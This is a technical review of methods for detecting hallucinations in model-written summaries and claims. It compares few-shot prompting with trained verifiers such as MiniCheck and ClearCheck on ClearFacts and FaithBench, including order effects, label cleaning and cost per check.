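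Some related experiments reorder parts of the case being judged instead of the demonstrations. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two sentences that GPT-4o had to compare for meaning. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reordered a list of answers from which a model had to pick the most factually accurate. Combining the judgements from seven orders raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.00% to 91.33%. This shows that a strong model's factual judgements can depend on the order of the answers, though asking seven times in the same order might have produced part of the gain.

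Tests with entailment and similar yes-or-no judgements give mixed results:

- *Reordering Examples Helps during Priming-based Few-Shot Learning* (2021) ran 100 random orders for each set of training examples. Accuracy on natural language inference averaged 67.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points across orders and sets.
- *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) ran all 24 orders of four-example prompts from CB on a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Later examples had more influence on the answers, but the difference between the first and last positions was only about 2%.
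- *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) asked a GPT-3 model whether an indirect reply meant yes or no. Three random orderings gave average accuracies of 79.6%, 78.6% and 78.9%.

The stability in the last experiment may partly result from its design. Each test question had its own randomly ordered examples, so orders that pushed some answers towards "yes" could have been offset by orders that pushed others towards "no". The average would then hardly change even if many individual answers did.

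*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) provides the closest parallel to a hallucination detector, using Mistral to separate illicit advertising from harmless text. The researchers shuffled the same demonstrations several times. Across these orderings, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.031 with four examples, 0.048 with eight, 0.015 with 16 and 0.006 with 64. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues (2021) still saw high variance with 16 examples.

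With 32 or more examples, accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers grouped the examples by label instead of mixing them. Putting illicit examples at the end raised the false-positive rate, while putting harmless ones there lowered it but risked missing illicit text. Recency bias would shift a hallucination detector's cut-off in the same way. Using 64 demonstrations in a detector would also mean including 64 documents in every call.

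### Order effects in newer models

Newer models seem less sensitive on average. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 points when only the order changed and 2.25 when only the set changed. Order mattered nearly as much as selection, but both effects were far smaller than the swings reported in 2021. Larger models were usually steadier. GPT-5 nano was an exception, with a standard deviation of 2.34 points across orders, although the study had no repeated runs to measure how much its answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

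Adding more examples may not make a detector less sensitive to their order if it reasons before giving its verdict. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five random orders of examples that included written reasoning. As the number of examples grew, the spread in results between orders stayed low on ordinary classification tasks but increased on reasoning tasks. Checking a summary against an article could behave like either kind of task, depending on whether the prompt asks for a one-word label or a chain of inferences.

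*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) includes a small test of demonstration order in an audit of models that handle both text and images. For two Gemini models, reordering the demonstrations changed 0% to 0.5% of results on 200 school maths problems, but 32% to 54% on 156 programming tasks.

Neither figure reveals much about hallucination verdicts. A maths problem has one correct number, which an answer copied from the last demonstration is unlikely to match, whereas a copied SUPPORTED or UNSUPPORTED is always plausible. Code, by contrast, allows many programs that do the same job, so a new order may simply lead the model to a different one.

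The programming result also lacks a control for random variation. For other parts of the audit, Paruchuri and colleagues measured this variation by running the same input six times in the same order. On medical questions with evidence passages, Gemini Pro gave more than one answer to 11% of questions across six identical runs, and Gemini Flash did so for 15%. When the passages were in six different orders, the figures were 20% and 21%, so more than half of the apparent order effects might have happened without reordering.

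### How to test a detector

A developer with a few hundred labelled cases could run the missing experiment by changing only the order of the demonstrations and keeping the instruction, the demonstrations themselves and the test cases the same. Using two SUPPORTED and two UNSUPPORTED demonstrations would rule out majority-label bias, and four demonstrations have only 24 orders, so the developer can try them all. Half of the orders end with SUPPORTED and half with UNSUPPORTED, so comparing the verdicts from the two halves measures recency bias directly.

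Eight demonstrations can be arranged in 40,320 orders, so testing a larger prompt requires a random sample of orders. Repeatedly moving the first example to the end is a shortcut that leaves the relative order of examples unbalanced. With examples A, B, C and D, it produces ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each example appears once in every position, but A comes before B in three of the four orders. Adding the reverse of each order balances every pair. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a check can't detect effects that its set of orders doesn't test, and that verdicts that agree across orders can still be wrong.

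The test cases should be half hallucinated and half sound, or the results should at least give sensitivity and specificity separately. Accuracy alone can hide a large effect, as in this invented result for 100 hallucinated and 100 sound summaries:

| Last demonstration | Hallucinated summaries flagged | Sound summaries passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | 65 | 95 | 80% |
| UNSUPPORTED | 95 | 65 | 80% |

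If the second order flags everything that the first one does, 60 of the 200 verdicts flip, even though accuracy is the same. The developer should then run one order twice. Paruchuri and colleagues estimate the effect of order by subtracting the share of answers that change between identical runs from the share that change between orders:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = \text{FlipRate}_{\text{perm}} - \text{FlipRate}_{\text{same}}$$

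If 10 verdicts differ between the identical runs, the estimate is 30% − 5%, or 25 percentage points. Both rates must come from the same number of runs, because every additional run is another chance for a verdict to change.

A low flip rate doesn't show that a detector is reliable, since one that flags everything never changes its verdict. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports average accuracy, the share of cases that are right in every order, and the share of answers that never change, whether right or wrong. If the detector provides probabilities, it also helps to compare the AUROC for each order. A similar AUROC in every order would suggest that the order mainly moves the cut-off, which calibration might correct. If the AUROC varies, some orders make the detector worse at telling hallucinated summaries from sound ones, and a new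 cut-off won't fix that.

The developer should repeat these tests with several sets of demonstrations, as Li, Wang and colleagues did, because one set may be unusually stable. They also used labelled development data to choose the best order. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders recovered over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled examples were enough to make the choice. But with two sets of maths problems, the best order for one did no better than a random order on the other. A detector whose order was chosen on news summaries might therefore need about 250 new labelled examples before it could check medical answers.

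## ClearFacts: nine examples against a trained fact verifier

Seo and colleagues tested 12 language models with nine demonstrations in the prompt and with none, and compared them with MiniCheck 7B, a small model trained to check claims against documents. Eleven of the 12 models scored higher with the demonstrations, and the best prompted models scored well above MiniCheck. But the prompt with demonstrations also had a stricter instruction, which may explain some of the improvement.

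### 1,749 statements and their labels

The test statements come from 14 existing datasets. Eleven belong to LLM-AggreFact, which consists mostly of model-written summaries and answers that people had checked against documents. The other three are SciFact, HOVER and CoverBench. HOVER's claims can need evidence from as many as four Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench includes claims about financial tables and structured data.

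Before sampling, Seo and colleagues had a model read each statement without its document and discard any that were unclear on their own, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." This removed about 42% of the statements. In a trial on 100 statements from each dataset, only 15 of RAGTruth's passed. A detector that checks a real chatbot would also have to judge statements like the other 85, so the scores below apply to self-contained statements. Seo and colleagues also dropped statements that copied the document almost word for word, and balanced the two labels.

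They then looked for errors in the remaining 1,749 labels:

1. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B judged every statement without demonstrations. For about 40% of the statements, at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. GPT-4o mini graded the reasoning behind those verdicts for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document. This left 344 statements where the reasoning passed all three checks.
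3. Two people examined each of the 344, spending about four minutes on each. At first they agreed on only 52.4% of them.

The labels were wrong in 117 cases, the statements were ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in the other 68. One ambiguous statement was that a betting company had apologised for a tweet. In the document, the company's spokesperson calls the tweet a joke and adds that "no offense was meant", which may or may not count as an apology.

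ClearFacts, the cleaned test set, contains 1,590 statements, including those with corrected labels. GrayFacts contains the 159 ambiguous ones. Mislabeled and ambiguous statements make up 16% of the 1,749 total, but Seo and colleagues warn against reading this as an error rate for the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data first.

### How MiniCheck learned the task

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced the first MiniCheck models and used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic errors. The best model had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. Seo and colleagues tested a later 7-billion-parameter version, which the company Bespoke Labs made by fine-tuning InternLM 2.5 on 35,000 examples.

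About 21,000 of these come from ANLI, a natural language inference collection whose human writers tried to fool a model. Llama 3.1 405B generated the other 14,000. For half of them, it started from a claim and wrote a document in which checking the claim requires combining several sentences. For the other half, it started from a document and wrote claims about it. Seo and colleagues give the reverse of the developer's figures, with 14,000 from ANLI and 21,000 synthetic.

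Bespoke Labs chose MiniCheck's training sources independently of LLM-AggreFact to keep test material out of the training data. ClearFacts therefore tests how well MiniCheck transfers to new data, although the task is the one it was trained on.

### How Seo and colleagues made the nine demonstrations

The demonstrations also came partly from ANLI. Seo and colleagues drew nine examples at random from its third and hardest part and from their own synthetic dataset, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o drafted the reasoning for each example, and the researchers checked and revised it. They gave all 12 models the same nine examples.

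Each demonstration here includes a document, a label, and the reasoning that leads from the document to the label. For the footbridge summary, the reasoning would be that the article gives a start date and a cost but no duration, so the six weeks are not attributable to it. The demonstrations therefore show the model how to check a statement as well as which statements count as attributable.

### Scores with and without the demonstrations

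The table gives macro F1 on ClearFacts, with "contradictory" counted as "not attributable". Its last two columns show the share of GrayFacts statements that each model accepted as supported, calculated from the results for each type of ambiguity.

| Model | F1, zero-shot | F1, nine demonstrations | Ambiguous accepted, zero-shot | Ambiguous accepted, nine demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 86% | 60% |
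| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 85% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 86% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 | 87% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 85% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.0 | about 84.4 | 56% | 39% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 81.2 | – | 56% | – |

MiniCheck tied with Qwen2.5 32B, a model more than four times its size, when Qwen was prompted without demonstrations. Every prompted model in the table except Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than MiniCheck when given demonstrations.

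Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model that didn't gain. Its few-shot score in the table is an average of its scores on four groups of datasets, weighted by size; the same calculation gives exactly 86.0 for its zero-shot score. Its 1.6-point fall could be chance, since each score on 1,590 statements has a sampling error of about 0.9 points. But Claude had the highest zero-shot score in the table, so the lack of a gain is still informative.

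Seo and colleagues made four more sets of nine examples and tested them on four models. Scores ranged from 86.4 to 87.4 for GPT-4o, 85.3 to 85.9 for Gemini, 83.5 to 84.7 for Qwen, and 73.4 to 75.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores varied much more in GA-ICL, where Qwen3-4B ranged from 14.7% to 72.0% depending on which two examples were used.

Several differences could explain the stability. With nine examples and balanced labels, one bad example is less likely to dominate. Every case got the same examples, so no search could retrieve a near-copy with the opposite label. All five sets also followed the same recipe and drew on the same two sources. The test shows that a developer who follows this recipe can expect similar results from a new draw of examples, but not that any nine examples would work. It also didn't vary the order of the examples separately from their content.

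### The instruction changed too

Both prompts offer the same three labels and ask for step-by-step reasoning, so neither feature can explain the gain. But the zero-shot prompt tells the model to accept a statement that is strongly implied, while the few-shot prompt tells it to reject a statement if any information is missing. A model that followed these instructions exactly would give the same borderline statement different verdicts under the two prompts, even without seeing an example.

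Stability across example sets doesn't show whether the examples or the new instruction produced most of the gain. If it was the instruction, replacing the examples would still change very little. Testing the few-shot prompt without its nine examples would help separate the two effects, but that test is missing. Seo and colleagues suggest that examples help because it is hard to write an instruction that covers every edge case. That is plausible, but comparing their two prompts can't confirm it.

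All 11 prompted models with published results accepted fewer of the ambiguous statements in GrayFacts under the few-shot prompt. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 85% to 62%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 89% to 63%.

The size of the change is partly an artefact of how statements were selected for GrayFacts. The candidates were statements on which GPT-4o, Gemini and two other models disagreed with the labels under the zero-shot prompt, usually because the models accepted a statement labelled unsupported. Almost any other prompt would have lowered those models' acceptance rates somewhat. But o1, Claude and Llama 3.1 8B were not used in the selection, and they also became stricter.

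Strictness could also explain why Claude didn't gain. It accepted only 56% of the ambiguous statements to begin with, the same share as MiniCheck, while the other models accepted at least 82%. A stricter prompt helps a detector that misses too many errors, but it can make an already strict one reject sound statements. Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity would show whether this happened to Claude.

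The gains also varied by dataset. On HOVER, GPT-4o rose from 78.2 to 85.4. On CoverBench, o1 fell from 81.9 to 78.5, o3-mini from 84.1 to 80.6 and Qwen2.5 32B from 76.3 to 73.1. Seo and colleagues think that nine examples can't cover CoverBench's many formats. The rule against missing information could also have contributed, because a total that a model has to calculate doesn't appear in the table even when it's correct.

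### How cleaning changed the rankings

Seo and colleagues ranked nine zero-shot and trained detectors on the original collection and on ClearFacts, the cleaned version, leaving out the four models that had helped find the errors. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth after the cleaning. It scored 73.4 to o1's 72.7 on the original collection, but 81.2 to o1's 85.4 on ClearFacts.

Most of this reversal seems to come from correcting the labels, and a smaller part from removing the ambiguous statements. Averaging the results for each group of datasets suggests that o1 was about one point ahead after the ambiguous statements were removed, and 4.2 points ahead after the labels were also corrected. Developers who use uncorrected labels may therefore pick the wrong detector when the scores are only a point or two apart.

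The cleaning method could favour prompted models. A statement reached the human annotators only if at least one of four prompted models disagreed with its label. If all four agreed with a wrong label, the label stayed, even if MiniCheck had the right verdict. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the verdict of at least one prompted model. The annotators rejected the model's reasoning in 68 cases, which limits the bias but doesn't fix wrong labels the annotators never saw.

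The scores on GrayFacts show how strongly this kind of selection can affect results. o1's macro F1 there is 9.4, far worse than guessing, so it contradicted nearly all the original labels. Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. But the selection alone could produce such a score, because a statement entered GrayFacts only if a model disagreed with its label, and large models tend to agree with one another. MiniCheck has the highest score on GrayFacts, 30.9, probably because its verdicts differ more from those of the four models, not because it handles ambiguity better.

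The same bias probably makes the gain from demonstrations look smaller. GPT-4o's zero-shot verdicts helped decide which labels to correct, so the corrections raised its zero-shot score in particular. On the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets, demonstrations raised its score by 6.5 points with the original labels and 4.5 with the corrected ones. A fairer check would have human annotators review a random sample of the statements where all the models agreed with the label. Seo and colleagues chose not to inspect those statements after preliminary tests suggested that they contained few errors.

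### Where MiniCheck falls behind

MiniCheck does well when a few sentences of the document are enough to check a claim. It does much worse when it has to combine information from several documents or calculate from a table.

| Datasets | Statements | o1, nine demonstrations | GPT-4o, nine demonstrations | MiniCheck | ClearCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 983 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
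| HOVER | 281 | 87.9 | 85.4 | 76.8 | 83.9 |
| CoverBench | 238 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 60.0 | 69.0 |

HOVER and CoverBench make up a third of ClearFacts but account for over 60% of MiniCheck's gap to o1. (SciFact, with only 89 statements, has little effect on the total.)

These scores come from the paper's appendix and differ from those in a main-text table. For example, few-shot o1 scores 90.9 on LLM-AggreFact in the appendix but 85.4 in the main text. The appendix scores, weighted by size, average to o1's overall score of 88.7, while the main-text scores average to 84.3. The main-text scores are close to those the appendix reports before label correction, so they may be left over from an earlier stage. The main-text table also gives few-shot Qwen2.5 32B an overall score of 81.2, but that is the model's zero-shot score.

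Large models make mistakes on multi-step problems too. One CoverBench statement gives the difference in infection rates between two groups in a malaria vaccine trial as 0.643. In the data, five of the 14 vaccinated people and all six people on a placebo were infected, so the difference is 1 − 5/14, or 0.643. GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated people, got 0.615 and wrongly rejected the statement. More often, the models missed a small part of the statement, such as the word "youngest" in "youngest son". This happened in 47% of the 68 cases where the model was at fault.

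### ClearCheck: training on chains of facts

ClearCheck is Seo and colleagues' attempt to teach a small model this kind of reasoning. They generated training statements from Wikipedia with Llama 3.1 405B, in a loop:

1. The model extracts a fact from an article, such as "Computers can execute programs."
2. It asks a question about the fact, such as what a computer program is.
3. It answers the question from another article, which provides the next fact.

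After several rounds, the model writes a statement that combines the facts, and the articles become the grounding documents. To make an unsupported version, the researchers remove some of the articles or alter a detail in the statement. These errors are induced, but removing articles leaves the statement's wording unchanged, so a detector can't spot those cases by style or length.

ClearCheck is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 25,200 such examples and 57,000 from ANLI. For each example, it was trained to imitate Llama 3.1 405B in giving both a bare verdict and a verdict with reasoning. It scored 83.8, compared with 81.1 for a version trained only on ANLI. In the main-text table, the added data raised the score on CoverBench from 58.5 to 66.0 and on HOVER from 75.6 to 81.0. HOVER's claims also come from Wikipedia, so part of the HOVER gain could reflect familiar material.

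When Seo and colleagues trained the model on all the data, including the new data, but only on verdicts without reasoning, it scored 80.9, no better than the ANLI version. It improved only when it was also trained to write out the reasoning, though it then scored the same whether or not it reasoned before answering.

ClearCheck also provides the study's cleanest comparison between prompting and training because it was trained from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the prompted models. Llama scored 67.2 with a zero-shot prompt, 73.9 with nine demonstrations and 83.8 after training on 82,200 examples. For a model of this size, training raised the score about ten points more than demonstrations did. Few-shot GPT-4o scored 3.5 points higher than ClearCheck, so whether training gives a better result than prompting depends on which model the developer would otherwise prompt.

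ClearCheck's advantage over MiniCheck is less certain. It led by 2.6 points on ClearFacts but by only 0.2 on the original collection. Cleaning the labels may have revealed a real difference, but it may also have favored ClearCheck, which was trained on verdicts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that also helped select the labels for annotators to review.

### Retests with newer models

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, tested newer models on 12 of the 14 datasets, leaving out SciFact and CoverBench. Each score is an average over the 12.

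| Detector | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| FaithLens, trained, 8 billion parameters | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 80.7 |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 |
| o1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 |

FaithLens, like ClearCheck, started from Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an explanation for each training example, and Si and colleagues discarded examples where DeepSeek's verdict was wrong or the explanation didn't help. They also tried each example as a demonstration and kept it only if it made the untrained model more confident of the right label on at least half of ten test cases. After fine-tuning, a second round of training rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untrained model to the right answer.

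The result suggests that a small trained detector can match a far larger prompted one, but the prompted models may have been capable of higher scores. Si and colleagues describe their test data as Seo and colleagues' cleaned version. Yet their scores for GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, MiniCheck and ClearCheck are all within about a point of those Seo and colleagues reported with uncorrected labels and, for the prompted models, no demonstrations. With the uncorrected labels, few-shot o1 scored 84.6 on LLM-AggreFact and 85.0 on HOVER. FaithLens averages 86.8 on LLM-AggreFact and 82.9 on HOVER, roughly level with o1, an older model, when o1 was given nine demonstrations.

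In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) used ClearFacts to test whether splitting a claim into parts helps a detector. Their baseline was a few-shot prompt asking the model to judge the whole claim at once. It scored 87.6 with Qwen3.5-122B and 86.2 with the larger Qwen3.5-397B, and splitting the claim lowered both scores. Across all the models they tried, including GLM-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the baseline scored between 83.7 and 87.6.

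None of these newer models beat the 88.7 that o1 reached with nine demonstrations, although the prompts may differ. One possible reason is that the remaining label errors limit how high a score can go. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger examined 50 of their system's errors and found that the two main causes were flawed or ambiguous labels and the system being too strict. They didn't test zero-shot prompts, so it's unclear from their results whether newer models still benefit from demonstrations.

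Training a small model doesn't guarantee a good detector. *SEVA* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to explain its verdicts. That model scored 69.0 on ClearFacts, below Llama 3.1 8B with nine demonstrations, and accepted only 64.1% of the supported statements.

MiniCheck has also done poorly on material unlike its training data. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system for finding peer-review comments that misstate the paper under review. With MiniCheck 7B as its verifier, the system's AUROC fell from 63.0 to 54.0, close to the 50 expected from guessing.

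*FISCAL* (2025) reports that MiniCheck's F1 on synthetic financial claims rose from 67.3 to 86.4 after further training on claims generated in the same way. The gains were smaller on two financial test sets from other researchers, where scores rose from 59.7 to 70.5 and from 53.1 to 60.7. Much of the gain on the synthetic claims may therefore come from learning how they were generated, as with HaluEval.

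### What each check costs

Si and colleagues report what each model cost to run on about 1,200 statements in December 2025. Dividing by 1.2 gives the cost of 1,000 checks. The table's cost for MiniCheck is based on the speed reported in Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*, about 200 milliseconds per check on one graphics processor (GPU), and the $0.80 an hour that Si and colleagues paid for their GPU.

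| Detector | Cost of 1,000 checks |
|---|---|
| o1 | $117 |
| GPT-5.2 | $12.75 |
| GPT-4o | $6.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | $1.00 |
| FaithLens | $0.08 |
| MiniCheck 7B | $0.04 |

MiniCheck is nearly 300 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 on these figures, but only if the GPU is always busy. Renting the GPU around the clock costs $19.20 a day, no matter how few checks it runs. GPT-5.2 is cheaper than MiniCheck below about 1,500 checks a day, GPT-4o below about 3,200 and DeepSeek-V3.2 below 19,200. If each chatbot answer contains ten claims to check separately, 1,500 checks cover only 150 answers.

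Demonstrations add to the cost of every prompted check. If the instruction and the case take up $t$ tokens, each of $k$ demonstrations takes $d$ tokens and the reply takes $r$, one check costs

$$p_{\text{in}}(t + kd) + p_{\text{out}}\,r$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of an input token and an output token. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the instruction and case take 1,000 tokens, and the reply takes 200. Without demonstrations, 1,000 checks cost $4. Nine demonstrations of 500 tokens each add $9, for a total of $13.

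The nine demonstrations are the same in every call and come before the case, so a provider may be able to store and reuse its processing of them. If it charged a tenth of the usual price for the repeated text, the demonstrations would add $0.90 instead of $9. Retrieving new examples for each case, as the nearest-neighbour rule does, would lose most of this saving.

Training adds a one-off cost. ClearCheck took about five hours to train on eight GPUs. Those 40 GPU-hours would cost $32 at the same hourly rate, though the more powerful GPUs that Seo and colleagues used may cost more. Generating the reasoning for 82,200 examples with a 405-billion-parameter model probably costs more than the training itself.

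With nine demonstrations, o1, the most expensive prompted model, scored only 1.4 points higher than GPT-4o on ClearFacts, but it cost 19 times as much to run in Si and colleagues' test.

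## FaithJudge: examples drawn from the same source text

Seo and colleagues used the same nine demonstrations for every statement. FaithJudge also puts nine demonstrations in the prompt, but they are all other models' summaries of the article that the detector is working on, in which human annotators have marked the errors. With these examples, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, a set of hard summaries on which the best zero-shot result was 68.8%. The drawback is that people have to annotate several summaries of an article before the detector can check a new summary of it.

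### 75 hard articles

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, started from the software company Vectara's leaderboard, which ranks language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. They took summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and ran five detectors on them. They kept an article only if the detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. After they removed articles with problems such as stray advertisements or sports terms that the annotators didn't know, 75 articles and 750 summaries remained.

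Most of the articles are about 100 to 400 words long. Some are designed to trick models, for example by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession to see whether a model will confuse them.

Eleven annotators marked each doubtful span of words with one of three labels:

- **Unwanted** spans contradict the article, or add something that is neither in the article nor true.
- **Benign** spans aren't in the article, but world knowledge or common sense supports them. The correct "2016" in the summary of the London mayoral race would be benign.
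- **Questionable** spans are ones that some people would call hallucinations and others wouldn't.

A summary with no marked spans is considered consistent. Two or three people judged each summary, first alone and then in discussion. Before discussion, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, although most annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. After discussion, agreement reached 0.749 (where 1 is perfect) for distinguishing unwanted from consistent summaries, but only 0.582 when questionable summaries formed a third category.

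Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any annotator had assigned and counted questionable summaries as hallucinated. The best detector they tried had a balanced accuracy of 62.31%. Most later FaithBench scores come from an easier version of the benchmark, in which a summary gets the worst label that a majority of its annotators support. That version leaves out the 151 benign and questionable summaries, a fifth of the total, so a detector only has to separate 396 unwanted summaries from 203 consistent ones.

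### Trained and zero-shot detectors on four datasets

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares trained detectors with zero-shot models on the more forgiving version and on three older collections. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) AggreFact's summaries come from models that predate ChatGPT, TofuEval's are of meetings, and RAGTruth's are of news articles.

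The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for detectors that judged each summary as a whole. All zero-shot models used the same step-by-step prompt. A dagger marks detectors that helped choose the FaithBench articles.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: HHEM-2.1-Open, 110 million parameters | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6† | 65.8 |
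| Trained: AlignScore, 355 million | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| Trained: MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| Trained: TrueTeacher, 11 billion | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3† | 62.5 |
| Zero-shot: Qwen2.5 7B | 72.8 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 53.4 | 65.7 |
| Zero-shot: Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 | 63.7 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 58.2 |
| Zero-shot: Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 73.2 |
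| Zero-shot: GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5† | 77.4 |
| Zero-shot: o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |

MiniCheck, the best trained detector, beat the prompted models of about its own size by at least 7.8 points on average and roughly tied with a model ten times larger. GPT-4o scored 3.9 points higher than MiniCheck. On ClearFacts, too, MiniCheck did about as well as a mid-sized prompted model and worse than the largest ones.

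HHEM, Vectara's own detector, scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries, even though its training data included RAGTruth's training set.

Selecting FaithBench summaries by disagreement among five detectors lowered those detectors' scores as a group, because at least one of them was wrong whenever they disagreed. Tamber and colleagues warn about this for HHEM. But AlignScore and MiniCheck were not used in the selection and did about as badly, so most of the difficulty seems to come from the summaries themselves. Leaving FaithBench out of the average would only narrow GPT-4o's lead over MiniCheck from 3.9 points to 3.0.

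In Bao and colleagues' tests on FaithBench, over 70% of the mistakes made by nine of the 13 detectors were unwanted hallucinations that they had classed as consistent. Tamber and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B split the summaries into claims, and all seven trained detectors they tested then scored higher on FaithBench. HHEM, for example, rose from 52.6% to 66.7%. Splitting may have helped because a detector flags more summaries when a single unsupported claim is enough to fail one, and these detectors had been flagging too few. Over all four datasets, however, MiniCheck's average fell from 73.5% to 71.2%.

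The wording of the instruction also affected scores. With a prompt from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, o3-mini's score on FaithBench rose from 63.3% to 68.8%, the highest of any zero-shot detector, but its average over the four datasets fell slightly. Bao and colleagues had found that a different FACTS prompt performed worse than a simple one for every OpenAI model they tried.

### Nine annotated summaries of the same article

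FaithBench has ten annotated summaries of each article, so Tamber and colleagues could run a leave-one-out test. They gave the judge nine of the summaries with their annotations, asked about the tenth, and compared the verdict with the human label. Each annotation contains the wrong words in the summary, the related words in the article, and the label.

For the footbridge article, one of the nine summaries might say that the council voted unanimously. The annotation would mark "unanimously" as unwanted and point to "7–2" in the article. The judge would then evaluate the summary that adds "six weeks".

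The table compares each model's balanced accuracy on FaithBench under this method with its best result from three zero-shot prompts.

| Judge | Best zero-shot | FaithJudge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% | +14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% | +8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% | +13.6 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68.8% | 84.0% | +15.2 |

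Five of the six gains are far larger than any from the nine general demonstrations on ClearFacts, where GPT-4o gained 4.0 points of macro F1, but the two test sets are too different to compare directly. FaithJudge also has its own instruction. Changing the instruction alone moved o3-mini's score by 5.5 points, so this difference could explain a few points of the gains, but hardly 15.

Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show what happened to Llama 3.1 8B. Tamber and colleagues give exact counts for FaithJudge with o3-mini, which flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. For the other cases, balanced accuracy and macro F1 together give approximate sensitivity and specificity.

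| Judge and prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, zero-shot | about 44% | about 94% |
| o3-mini, FaithJudge | 81% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | about 29% | about 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FaithJudge | at least 74% | at most 48% |

Without examples, o3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B both passed most of the bad summaries. With examples, both flagged far more. The examples improved o3-mini, which caught nearly twice as many hallucinations while its false alarms rose from about 6% to 13% of the sound summaries. Llama 3.1 8B lost as much specificity as it gained in sensitivity, so the examples made it more likely to flag any summary but no better at telling good ones from bad. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the slightly smaller Qwen2.5 7B gained 14 points.

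Tamber and colleagues also varied the number of annotated summaries given as examples. As they added more, sensitivity rose markedly and specificity fell slightly, so the judge became more willing to flag summaries. Their plot continues to ten examples, but the last point has to be ignored because the tenth example is the annotated version of the summary being tested.

Even with nine examples, o3-mini missed 74 unwanted summaries. Combining judges didn't help: a majority vote of four models, o3-mini among them, scored 80.2%.

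o3-mini also misclassified most of the benign summaries, even with nine annotated examples in the prompt. Asked to sort summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted, it put only 10 of the 84 benign ones in the right category and called 51 of them consistent. Benign additions are true or sensible but not supported by the article, so a model has to disregard its background knowledge to detect them.

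### Whether the examples give away the answer

A poster that Tamber and colleagues made for the paper shows FaithJudge's evaluation of a summary by the model Grok 3. The source article, about an explosion at a chemical plant in China, describes the chemical paraxylene as "reportedly carcinogenic". FaithJudge flags the summary for calling it "carcinogenic" and for changing "no reports of casualties" after an earlier explosion to "no casualties".

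Several models could easily make these errors, because shortening a text tends to remove words like "reportedly". If one of the annotated summaries already had "carcinogenic" marked as an error, the judge would only have to spot the same word in the new summary, which is much easier than checking each claim against the article.

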